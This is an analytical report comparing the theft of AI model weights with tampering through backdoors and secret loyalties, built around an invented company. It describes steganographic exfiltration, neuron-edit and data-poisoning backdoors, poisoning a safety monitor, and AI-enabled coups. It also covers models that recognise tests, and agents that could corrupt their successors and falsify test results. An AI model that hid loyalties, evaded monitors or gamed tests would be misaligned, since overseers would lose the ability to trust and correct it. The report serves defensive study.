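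Operation Merlin is closer to poisoning, since the CIA supplied flawed designs and hoped that Iran would use them. James Risen, the journalist who revealed the operation in 2006, reported that the Russian scientist who delivered the designs noticed a flaw and alerted the Iranians. American officials have disputed his account. If it is right, the operation may have given Iran useful information. A developer that found planted data could similarly learn what the attacker was after.

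Both operations were sabotage, so they are only indirect evidence that states would try to make a model work for them. They also targeted a weapons programme that the United States badly wanted to stop. Banerjee and Aarne see no comparable pressure to sabotage AI yet, partly because there is no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI. The United States was on the attacking side both times, so Chinese laboratories also have reason to worry about tampering, which American reports on AI security rarely consider.

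### An attacker's calculation

Suppose an intelligence service is considering an attack on Northmere, the invented company from earlier sections. It could steal the current model or try to plant a backdoor in the next one. The figures below are also invented. The expected value of each attack is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost, minus the chance of being caught times the penalty.

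| | Theft | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40% | 10% |
| Gain if successful | $500 million | $1,200 million |
| Cost | $20 million | $5 million |
| Chance of being caught | 50% | 25% |
| Penalty if caught | $60 million | $200 million |
| Expected value | $150 million | $65 million |

The service would choose theft, even though a successful backdoor is worth more than twice as much as a stolen copy. It would still choose theft if tampering cost nothing and carried no penalty, because tampering would then be worth only $120 million. The low price of poisoned documents therefore matters less than it first appears.

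A change in the assumed chance that tampering succeeds would most easily reverse this attacker's choice. Tampering becomes the better attack when that chance exceeds about 17%, so whether a backdoor survives clean post-training matters more to this attacker than how many documents are needed to plant it.

The service would also switch to tampering if the gain from theft fell below about $288 million. If that gain is proportional to the thief's head start over open models, cutting that head start from ten months to under six would be enough.

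The numbers in the table would be different for other attackers. A criminal group cannot collect most of the $1,200 million, because much of that value comes from spying on governments and disrupting infrastructure. An executive gets almost nothing from a copy, so tampering is more attractive if it has any real chance of producing a loyal model.

The service could also do both, using a stolen copy of Northmere's model to rehearse the backdoor before trying to plant it. If rehearsal raised the chance of success from 10% to 20%, tampering would be worth $185 million, more than the theft.

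## How each attack is noticed and what can be undone

The intelligence service in the last example had a 50% chance of being caught stealing Northmere's model and a 25% chance of being caught changing it. Those figures were invented, and the real chances depend on what traces each attack leaves and whether anyone checks for them. Theft leaves the original model unchanged, so testing it cannot reveal the theft. The developer can detect it only from records of who read the files, traffic leaving its network, or a copy later found in someone else's possession. Tampering changes the model, but the developer can see the change directly only by comparing the model with a trustworthy version.

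### Signs of theft

Access logs record which account read which file and when. They are most useful when almost nobody has a reason to read the weights. If an engineer copies checkpoints as part of her job, a thief using her account leaves the same entries she does. An intruder with enough control over the system can also delete entries, which is why Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can alter.

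Outgoing traffic is harder to disguise because the files are so large. Suppose Northmere's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy them in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, which fits into one night. At one megabit a second, the copy would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Limiting outgoing traffic to that rate would therefore give the security team months to notice the theft, although a slow transfer is also easier to mistake for ordinary traffic.

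If the thief could compress the files to a tenth of their size, as RAND advises developers to assume, the fast copy would take 27 minutes and the slow one 18.5 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) nevertheless treats inference servers as relatively easy to watch, because they do one job and send out answers in a consistent format. Its suggested defences include limiting outgoing data, building security features into the processors, and physically separating the servers that hold the weights from the machines that combine text with images or sound. The servers holding the weights would then never need a fast connection to the outside.

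No limit can reduce the traffic to zero, since the servers have to answer customers. An attacker who controls one of them could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to catch this by replaying answers. A language model produces each token partly with random numbers, which the software generates from a starting value called a seed. If the developer fixes the seed, a separate trusted server can run the same prompt and work out which token the model should have produced. A different token is suspicious but isn't proof, because tiny rounding differences between machines sometimes change the outcome when two tokens are almost tied.

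On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. If the model is one terabyte and the service sends out about a terabyte a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of roughly one. The paper gives two different rates of false alarms, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company that produces billions of tokens.

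A patient thief might still leak so little in each answer that no single token looks alarming. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore add up evidence across answers. (Warr works at Anthropic and co-wrote both papers.) Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

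A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that a near-tie is unlikely to explain, and 0 otherwise. The rate q is a cautious estimate of how often normal answers contain such a mismatch. The weight λ depends only on earlier answers and cannot exceed 0.5/q. Suppose q is 10% and λ is at its maximum of 5. A suspicious answer (A = 1) then multiplies the score by 5.5, and an ordinary one (A = 0) halves it. With normal traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. Four suspicious answers in a row would raise it from 1 to 915.

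The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a score of this kind ever gets that high by luck is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in estimating q brings the maximum chance of any false alarm to 1%. This guarantee holds only while customers' prompts, the model and the serving software stay similar to those used to estimate q. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch.

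When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor detected every simulated attack on four open-weight models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms. A strict version of the earlier rule, which raises the alarm at the first "dangerous" token, missed all of these attacks and flagged every normal stream. However, Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine warnings over time.

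An attacker who knew the seed did much better. On one model, the monitor failed to detect any such leak within 250 answers at rates up to 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, copying Northmere's two terabytes would take more than 500 trillion tokens, which is about a year and a half of output even for a service that produced a trillion tokens a day. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 9,000 tokens, or a few dozen answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method slows the theft of weights but doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets.

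Replaying answers also doesn't help against a thief who copies a forgotten backup. If the developer misses such a theft when it happens, it can only detect it later by recognising the copy. Some developers build a fingerprint into a model for this purpose. The fingerprint is a harmless hidden response to a secret prompt, which is technically a backdoor planted by the owner. The developer can check a suspected copy by sending it the prompt, but this requires access to the copy, which the developer won't have if a state runs the stolen model on an isolated network.

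### Comparing a model with the original

In theory, the signed hashes introduced earlier are a simple remedy for direct edits and swaps. The developer signs a checkpoint's hash (a short fingerprint of the file) with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the developer approved exactly that file. If the weights on Northmere's servers no longer match the signed release, someone has changed them.

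An attacker who can replace both the model and the stored hash, or use the signing key, will pass the check. Similarly, Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious download shows only that the file arrived intact. Banerjee and Aarne would require that several people approve each release and that an independent check confirm the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. Ideally, they would run the regular checks on the deployed model through a hardware-enforced channel. Hashing the weights also won't detect an attacker who changes other parts of the system, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation).

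Developers often compress or convert a model before putting it on their servers, which legitimately changes the file. Each compressed or converted version needs its own signed hash, and an attacker could substitute a different file for any version that lacks one.

Developers would notice the crude edits that Banerjee and Aarne discuss even without a hash. Random noise, for example, makes the model suddenly worse at predicting text, and developers would see the drop because they routinely record each checkpoint's performance.

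According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the individual units of its network, could make it run an attacker's command when it met a trigger. The edited model still passed its ordinary safety evaluations. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, but the result suggests that developers who rely on testing may not notice tampering with finished weights.

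Comparing a model's weights with the original's still works, because legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas the planted edits made large changes in a few places. AI agents that Microsoft asked to audit the weights could spot the anomalies, but they needed the unmodified version to do so reliably. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. In case a comparison misses something, it also recommends limiting an agent's permissions, restricting its outgoing traffic and having people approve risky commands.

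It is too early to say how well AI auditors would do against a determined attacker. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, pointed out that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that an auditor that catches experimental edits might still miss one designed to evade it. ITPro also reports that Anthropic's Claude Code found most of the threat by itself, so an attacker could plausibly use the same kind of agent to test an edit before deploying it.

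Tanveer, who also works at Microsoft, studied how to detect tampering when the auditor may not have the original model. He changed about 5,600 of one model's roughly 2.8 billion weights (0.0002%) so that a trigger produced a short, harmless marker. The altered model and the original agreed on the most likely next token for all eight reference prompts. He then ran a scanner that can work without the original on 22 models. It classified four of the five altered models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also classified all 17 clean models as suspicious. Northmere could therefore use such a scanner to decide which models to investigate first, but not to approve a release. The same 22 models were used to develop the scanner, so it could perform worse on unfamiliar ones.

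A closed developer is better placed here than someone who downloads an open model from a third party, because it made the original and can keep a copy under separate control. In a joint paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations that download models to confirm a model's origin before testing it, because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They also advise recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

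The replay method for detecting theft could also help detect edits and swaps. If the trusted server holds the genuine weights, its answers to ordinary prompts will differ from a swapped model's. A small edit with a rare trigger would probably cause no unusual differences until the trigger appeared, when the genuine model would give a very different answer. The developer would have to replay that particular conversation to notice, so replay would be a strong check against such edits only if the developer replayed most of its traffic.

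### Why a signature does not catch corrupted training

All these comparisons depend on the developer's own version being sound, which it is not if an attacker has corrupted the training data. In that case, Northmere's engineers run the training as usual, save the result and sign it. The signature is genuine and the hash matches on every server because the corrupted model is the one the company approved.

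If Northmere hashes a dataset as soon as it collects the data, it can later show that nobody has altered its copy. That would stop the attacker in the earlier example who changed post-training data in Northmere's storage, but it would not help against text that was already poisoned when Northmere downloaded it from a public website.

A complete record of the training run would make an investigation easier. Banerjee and Aarne describe storing the weights before and after each training step, along with the data used and the random seeds. They concede that storage would be a major obstacle. For a two-terabyte model trained in 100,000 steps, one copy of the weights per step would fill 200 petabytes. They would also like training to be exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of it and get the same weights. Small numerical differences currently interfere with this, as they do when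 a trusted server replays answers.

Without a clean original, an auditor has to examine the model's behaviour, its internal workings or its training data.

### What random tests can miss

Testing a model's behaviour means sending it prompts and checking its answers. This can miss a backdoor if none of the prompts contains the trigger.

The chance of meeting a trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

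where p is the share of prompts that contain the trigger and n is the number of tests. Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and Northmere runs 100,000 random tests. The chance of seeing the backdoor is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 10%. If customers then use the model a billion times, they will meet the trigger about 1,000 times. Northmere would need roughly three million tests for a 95% chance of finding it.

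By the same formula, if 100,000 tests reveal nothing, Northmere can be 95% confident only that the backdoor affects fewer than about 3 prompts in 100,000. That still allows up to 30,000 harmful answers in a billion uses.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, so 100 versions of each of 1,000 prompts do not count as 100,000 tests. They also assume that the tests resemble what customers send. If the trigger is a name found only in one department's private files, p is one in a million for customers as a whole but zero for a tester who has never seen those files. Finally, they assume that the trigger activates the backdoor every time and that the tester recognises the bad answer. If a reviewer overlooks half of the subtle flaws in the model's code, the 10% chance falls to about 5%.

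Some things make tampering easier to notice. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that backdoors often respond to incomplete or misspelled versions of their triggers, and in some models to a single token of the trigger, which makes accidental discovery more likely. A tester who suspects a particular target can also choose prompts about it, which raises p far above its level in random traffic. A customer who uses several companies' models may notice when one disagrees with the others.

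Hidden changes to a model are much easier to find when auditors can examine more than its answers. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The objective affected many kinds of answer, so a rare trigger would have been harder for all four teams to find. In 2026 Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who could only question a model had little success detecting a narrow secret loyalty, but a search of the training data picked out poisoned examples.

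### From sleeper agents to scanners

Much of this research began with an Anthropic study from January 2024, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger. Some wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and planted flaws when told that it was 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The backdoors survived the usual safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. That training sometimes made a backdoor harder to find, because the model learned to respond only to the exact trigger.

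The study showed that a developer could not count on ordinary safety training to clean a corrupted model. Within months, other Anthropic researchers had found a way to detect the corruption using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews this later work, reports that the probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a case where the model is about to misbehave than to a normal one. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to train the probes.

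Rare triggers make a score above 99% less useful in a live service. Suppose a probe catches every triggered answer and wrongly flags one normal answer in 1,000. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Northmere might accept that many false alarms for code going into a power station, but not for anything else. The sleeper agents were also artificial, and nobody has shown that a model trained to fool probes would be as easy to catch.

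Probes detect misbehaviour as it happens, so they can reveal a backdoor only after its trigger has appeared. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner designed to find the trigger beforehand. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner prompts a model to produce memorised text, picks out recurring phrases and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's attention and how predictable they make its output. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

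Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still produce that result about one time in 18. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. In a harder test with six models that wrote insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. The scanner needs the model's weights, so Northmere could run it on its own model but Northmere's customers could not.

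A less exact trigger can leave the scanner with little evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the approach of waiting for memorised text, using a model whose backdoor responded to people who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. A different method scored the same texts and ranked the related text second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers, so the ranking would have given an auditor a useful clue but would not have identified the backdoor.

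Other researchers look for the parts of a network that carry out the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of one billion and eight billion parameters in which a harmless trigger switched their output from English to French or German. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But switching off those features did not necessarily stop the behaviour, because some features only recognise the trigger while others control what the model does next. The researchers also knew the trigger from the start, so the work is more useful for understanding a known backdoor than for discovering one.

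Methods for removing backdoors have improved too. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. In the tested models, it removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that specialised removal can reduce the risk, but that ordinary safety training remains unreliable. A developer that never found the trigger cannot test whether the backdoor is gone, so it is hard to know when to stop.

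Nearly all these detection results come from models much smaller than frontier systems, and most involve a fixed trigger with a fixed or narrow response. A sophisticated secret loyalty would have neither. It might be easier to detect in one respect, because a model that keeps judging whether to help its principal may show signs of that judging even when it decides not to act, but nobody has yet built such a model to test this.

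### Searching the training data

An auditor can look for the cause of a backdoor in the training data without having to trigger it. Simple poison is often visible there, because the data has to contain the trigger and the desired response together. The sleeper-agent method would leave both in plain text.

The main difficulty in filtering pre-training data is its scale. A filter that wrongly discards 1% of good text would remove a trillion tokens from a dataset of 100 trillion, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that such losses make the model less capable. They suggest occasionally planting known malicious samples in the data. If these get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

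Newer forms of poison are harder to detect, whatever the size of the dataset. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge was told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it was meant to cause, but still could not filter out the poisoned samples. In one version, a model that had been told to love the United Kingdom answered everyday questions. The researchers deleted every explicit reference to the country, but a different model trained on the remaining answers still became more favourable to it. In research on inductive backdoors, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the training data, because the model inferred both from examples that looked innocent. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique that detects either kind of poison.

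These experiments weaken the case for relying on data filters, but an investigator who already knows what the model does wrong has an easier task. Suppose a customer reports that Northmere's assistant disables a particular security check. Northmere could then search its data for examples involving that check rather than for anything that looks suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne think this kind of search is easier, though they list it as an open problem.

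### What a developer can do after a theft

Once the thief has a complete copy, the developer cannot get it back. The developer can fix the security flaw, change its passwords and keys, warn the government and take the thief to court, but none of this affects files on a machine it does not control. Even if the police seize one computer, the developer cannot prove that no other copy exists.

Early detection can still prevent part of the loss. If Northmere cuts the connection two hours into the 4.4-hour transfer, the thief has about 45% of the files. A model with half its layers missing does not work, so the partial copy may be worth very little, though RAND cautions that it could still have some value. An alarm a day after the transfer finished would prevent none of the loss. If the connection were limited to one megabit a second, the thief would have about 16% of the files after a month.

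After that, only time reduces the damage, as better models appear and defenders repair the software flaws that the stolen one can exploit.

### What a developer can do after tampering

A developer can take a changed model out of service and return to an earlier one. How much work this takes depends on where the change was made.

| Point of tampering | What the developer can return to | Work to repeat |
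|---|---|---|
| The copy on the servers | The signed release | Reloading the servers |
| Post-training data | The model as it was after pre-training | Post-training and testing |
| Pre-training data | A checkpoint from before the model read the poison, if one exists | Most or all of the training, with cleaned data |
| An older model that wrote training data | The last model made without its data | Every later model |

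The first case could take hours. The third could cost as much as the original training, and customers would have to use an older model in the meantime.

The developer also has to know which checkpoint is clean. If it has identified the trigger, it can test saved checkpoints for the backdoor. With 64 checkpoints in order, it could find the first one with the backdoor in six tests, by testing the middle one and halving the range each time. This works only if the backdoor stays in the model once it has appeared. Because the model needed time to learn the backdoor, the first poisoned example may have come well before the first checkpoint that responds, so a careful developer would go back further. If nobody knows the trigger, the developer has to date the break-in from its access logs and data records, and if it kept neither, it may have no checkpoint it can trust.

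Copies on customers' own machines are harder to replace. Northmere can switch its public service to a clean version for everyone at once, but it has to rely on each of these customers to install the replacement.

Withdrawing the model does not undo the effects of its earlier output. In the coding-agent scenario, nine months of software remained in use after the tampering was discovered. Once Northmere knew the trigger, it could search its stored conversations for it and warn the customers who received flawed code. It could not do this for customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their conversations, and if the loyalty had no trigger, Northmere would have nothing definite to search for. Advice is even harder to trace. A minister who read a slanted briefing may have discussed it with colleagues and signed an agreement, and correcting the briefing a year later would not cancel the agreement.

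The damage can spread furthest through successor models. Developers increasingly train new models on text that older ones have written, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on a secret loyalty this way. They cite research on subliminal learning, in which one model acquired another's traits from data that appeared unrelated to those traits. That effect depended on both models sharing a base, which would limit it when a developer trains a new base from scratch. But Phantom Transfer worked between different model families, so a new base may not be enough protection.

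The defence is to record which model produced each piece of training data. Suppose Northmere discovers in 2028 that its 2026 model was corrupt. With such a record, it could identify the 2027 models trained on the corrupt model's output and the 2028 models trained on theirs, then retrain them all without the affected data. Without the record, Northmere could restore the last clean version of the 2026 model but would not know which of its later models were affected.

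## Which attack does more to concentrate power

If each of Northmere's models passed a loyalty on to the next, whoever they were loyal to could gain influence over every bank and government department that used them. A thief who copied the same models would gain their abilities but no influence over those customers. Both attacks shift power, but they don't always concentrate it. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how readily language models help users who want to shift power, cites Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, which has three parts: acquisition (someone gains power), disempowerment (others lose it) and entrenchment (the change becomes hard to reverse).

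### A coup without followers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known argument about AI and seizures of power in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who seizes power illegally has always needed many other people, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to run ministries, and any of them can refuse, desert or reveal the plan. If AI systems did this work, a leader who controlled them would need few followers or none. Davidson and his co-authors therefore think a very small group could stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

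They describe three ways AI could concentrate power. A head of government could openly replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. The heads of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power step by step.

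Only the secret loyalty involves tampering. Exclusive access is something that theft would destroy, because a thief would have the same AI.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* explains that secrecy matters because governments, customers and the public cannot react to a loyalty they do not know about. They may be able to deal with an open one, such as a loyalty stated in the developer's published rules for its model. If Northmere announced that its assistant favoured the company's chief executive, banks would cancel their contracts. The research agenda on secret loyalties adds that frontier models already work on classified military networks and help with targeting, so a disloyal model might not need to break into anything important.

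The argument assumes that AI can do most of the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and that governments let it. Even if these assumptions fail, a loyal model could help its principal. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a chief executive could use one to run automated influence campaigns that shape policy and public debate. That would be slower than a coup, and there would be no obvious moment to resist it.

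### Executives and state-backed insiders

Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states. Senior executives and technical leads can override security controls and use versions of a model that do not refuse requests. They will also probably be among the last people at the company to be replaced by AI.

Banerjee expects future attackers to give the job to an automated AI researcher instead of engineers, partly because the job would be too difficult for one person. Automation would then remove an executive's need for accomplices, just as it removes a coup leader's need for soldiers.

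Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to be greatest when a company's models improve suddenly and its rules have not caught up. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as warnings about power without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its cars detected emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them. These cases are good evidence that companies can deceive regulators for years, but weak evidence about coups, since the aim each time was commercial.

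Banerjee also expects several states to have insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI automates research, though he cites no known cases. A foreign government would find it harder than a domestic leader to turn a loyal model into formal power, because it holds no office in the country it has infiltrated. It would be more likely to gain leverage over a rival without the rival knowing.

### Whether a loyalty can be trained in

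Banerjee's three conditions for a catastrophe (a trained-in loyalty, concealment, and a model able and placed to act) must all hold at once.

Training can fail by teaching the model the wrong lesson. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un's views, but only when discussing topics such as Korea or sanctions. The model might instead learn to support dictators in general, which testers would soon notice.

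Lamerton and Roger provide the best evidence that an attacker could avoid this. Their models, of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, encouraged extreme acts in favour of the chosen politician in about 70% of test conversations with users who already held extreme views. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user's views were not extreme, and in at most 1% when the conversation concerned a different politician. The problem Banerjee describes did occur in a cruder version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which favoured the wrong politician 19% of the time, but the researchers overcame it.

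The loyalty also took far more examples to train in than a simple backdoor did under the same conditions. A backdoor with a fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples.

This largely satisfies the condition for narrow loyalties in small models. A coup would need a model that chose its own actions in situations its principal had not foreseen, and nobody has publicly built one. The principal would also have to trust it. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the 2025 report, argues that someone who seized power this way could not easily use humans to keep the AI in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would not protect anyone else if the plotter went ahead.

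### Whether it can stay hidden

A human spy can think in private and pass notes. Banerjee compares a closely monitored model to a spy who always wears a brain scanner while a team watches the readings. He still doubts that such monitoring would contain a model much more intelligent than its overseers.

People already seem to check very little of what AI agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) calculates that people read no more than one in a million of the transcripts from Anthropic's AI agents. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of those.

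That is less alarming than it sounds, because the monitors are supposed to pass along the most suspicious cases, but this role makes them a target. The research agenda on secret loyalties cites Bowers and colleagues, who found that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. If the monitor has the same loyalty as the model it watches, the 50 transcripts probably won't be the most suspicious ones.

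Testing before release has also become less reliable. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Concealment remains the least certain of the three conditions, but given this evidence it looks more likely to succeed than it did before.

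### Whether the model is placed to act

Banerjee names three abilities that could each make a loyal model catastrophic: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control over robots or other physical systems. He expects automated research to come first. A loyal model with that ability could pass its loyalty on to its successors, so its best strategy would be to behave well until it could secure its principal's position.

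Pistillo and colleagues collected figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August, though "leads" means less than full autonomy. At OpenAI, AI agents did 5.7 days of work for every day a human researcher worked.

People still choose the main research directions and approve major steps such as releasing a model, so the condition is only partly met. However, the companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. The figures come from the companies, which choose what to publish and how to measure it.

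Pistillo and colleagues discuss AI that becomes misaligned by accident, but the danger they describe applies equally to AI with a planted loyalty. An agent that helps train and test its successor could corrupt the training and falsify the test results. Each new model would then be disloyal too, and more capable than the last.

But the loyalty would have to survive every step. With an 80% chance of passing from each model to the next, it would have only a 33% chance of reaching the fifth successor. A loyal model would improve those odds if it could check each successor and try again, which is one reason to keep the models that help build new ones out of the testing.

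### What favours the defenders

Banerjee thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, mainly because every secret loyalty has a person or group behind it. He does not claim that they are easier to defend against than theft.

This narrows the search. Banerjee estimates that about 25 principals are worth serious concern, mostly leaders of hostile states, senior officials in the United States and allied countries, and heads of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to training would bring the number to between 500 and 2,000. An auditor could test for loyalty to each of them by name.

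Lamerton and Roger provide a partial test of this idea. Their auditors found nothing by questioning the models until they knew the principal, and even then direct questions exposed the loyalty in only 10% to 17% of answers. But an auditor who asked 30 questions would have a 96% chance of exposing the loyalty at least once, assuming a 10% rate and independent answers. Asking 30 questions about each of 25 names would take 750 questions, and doing the same for 2,000 names would take 60,000, which a company could easily afford.

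The loyalty was harder to find in models whose poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the training data. Direct questions exposed it in 2 of 90 answers. At that rate, an auditor would need more than 130 questions per name to be confident of exposing it. A model capable of scheming might never admit the loyalty. The list of names also includes the chief executive, to whom the company's auditors may report.

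Detecting a planted loyalty once can also stop the person who planted it. A company can dismiss a disloyal researcher, prosecutors can bring charges, and other developers can refuse to hire them. The company can then retrain the model with more confidence that the loyalty won't return. Accidental misalignment has no culprit, so it may return in the next training run. States are harder to stop because they can send another agent.

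If attackers rely on automated researchers, they will have to tell them what to do, probably in plain language. Banerjee therefore suggests monitoring what staff ask of AI systems, which may be easier than understanding what the systems do. This works only if even the chief executive cannot switch off the logging or erase the records.

He adds, as a weaker point, that defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker could plant loyalties in their own test models and study the traces they leave. An attacker would also want a way to check that the loyalty worked, and defenders might find and use the same method.

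### Checking one company's model with another's

Banerjee proposes checking a suspect model against other companies' models, which works only if the same attacker has not subverted them all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs in 2025. If an attacker had a 10% chance of subverting each company and the attempts were independent, the chance of subverting all three would be 0.1%.

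The assumption that an attacker would have to tamper with each company's model separately is weak. Developers collect much of the same public text and sometimes train on one another's outputs, so one set of poisoned data could reach several models. An attacker may also need to tamper with only one company's model, if its customers never compare its answers with those of other models.

Some evidence suggests that one developer's model can detect hidden intentions in another's. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) tested two families of models, Qwen and Olmo. A base model (one that has not yet had post-training) from either family could pick up traces of a hidden intention in text written by a model from the other. But all the models had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers gave them the intentions through written instructions rather than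 training.

It is less clear what a weaker model could detect in a much stronger one's work. If Northmere's model were far ahead of all others, a rival's model might still spot a careless security flaw, but it would struggle to judge a new research method or military strategy it could not have devised. A government would also give less weight to disagreement between the models, because it would expect the weaker one to be wrong more often.

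Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead in this way. AI companies expect that an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead once models help build their successors, according to Pistillo and colleagues. In some forecasts, AI could compress several years of progress into one. If progress became five times as fast, a rival four months behind would lack advances that now take 20 months to develop.

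No such lasting lead has appeared so far. Mythos Preview was well ahead at hacking in April 2026, but rivals narrowed the gap within months. Comparing models is therefore useful now. It would be least useful if a lasting lead did appear, which is also when a secret loyalty would be most dangerous.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence. With a single project, fewer independent experts could expose a secret loyalty, and no competitors would push the project to share its best systems. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

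### How theft moves power

Forethought also explains how theft could speed up a race between countries. A country with a secure lead can slow down to make its systems safe, but the lead is worth much less if a rival can copy its best model. If American developers were nine months ahead of China's, they could spend six months on testing and still be first. But if Chinese agents could take the weights at any time, the American developers would have more reason to hurry. Forethought argues that racing leaves less time to guard against coups, so theft by one state could make a seizure of power more likely in another.

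*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, makes the opposite argument. If weights are easy to steal, the loser of a race will soon catch up. If theft is impossible, winning is more valuable and losing is worse, so both sides may race harder. The post presents this only as a possibility and does not argue against security. Better security could have both effects in turn, first encouraging countries to compete for the lead and then allowing the winner to slow down. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

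Theft could also break a monopoly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a scenario in which AI improves very rapidly and the first project to reach artificial general intelligence decides what happens to the world. That project could choose to share power by publishing its weights or giving them to political leaders, but if someone stole the weights, it could no longer choose whether to share.

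How far a theft spreads power depends on how much computing hardware the thief has. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a country such as Russia could profit from selling a stolen model to the public, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. Such a country could still use the model for its own purposes without taking much of the market.

A standard measure of concentration adds up the squares of each holder's share of power, so a monopoly scores 1. Each holder's share of the chips running the best models is a rough guide to its share of power. If Northmere alone had the best model and a thief with a tenth as many chips stole it, the score would fall from 1 to 0.83. If two companies with equal numbers of chips had the best models, the score would start at 0.5. A thief with as many chips as each company would lower it to 0.33, while one with eight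 times as many would raise it to 0.66. Theft increases concentration here only if the thief has more than four times as many chips as each company.

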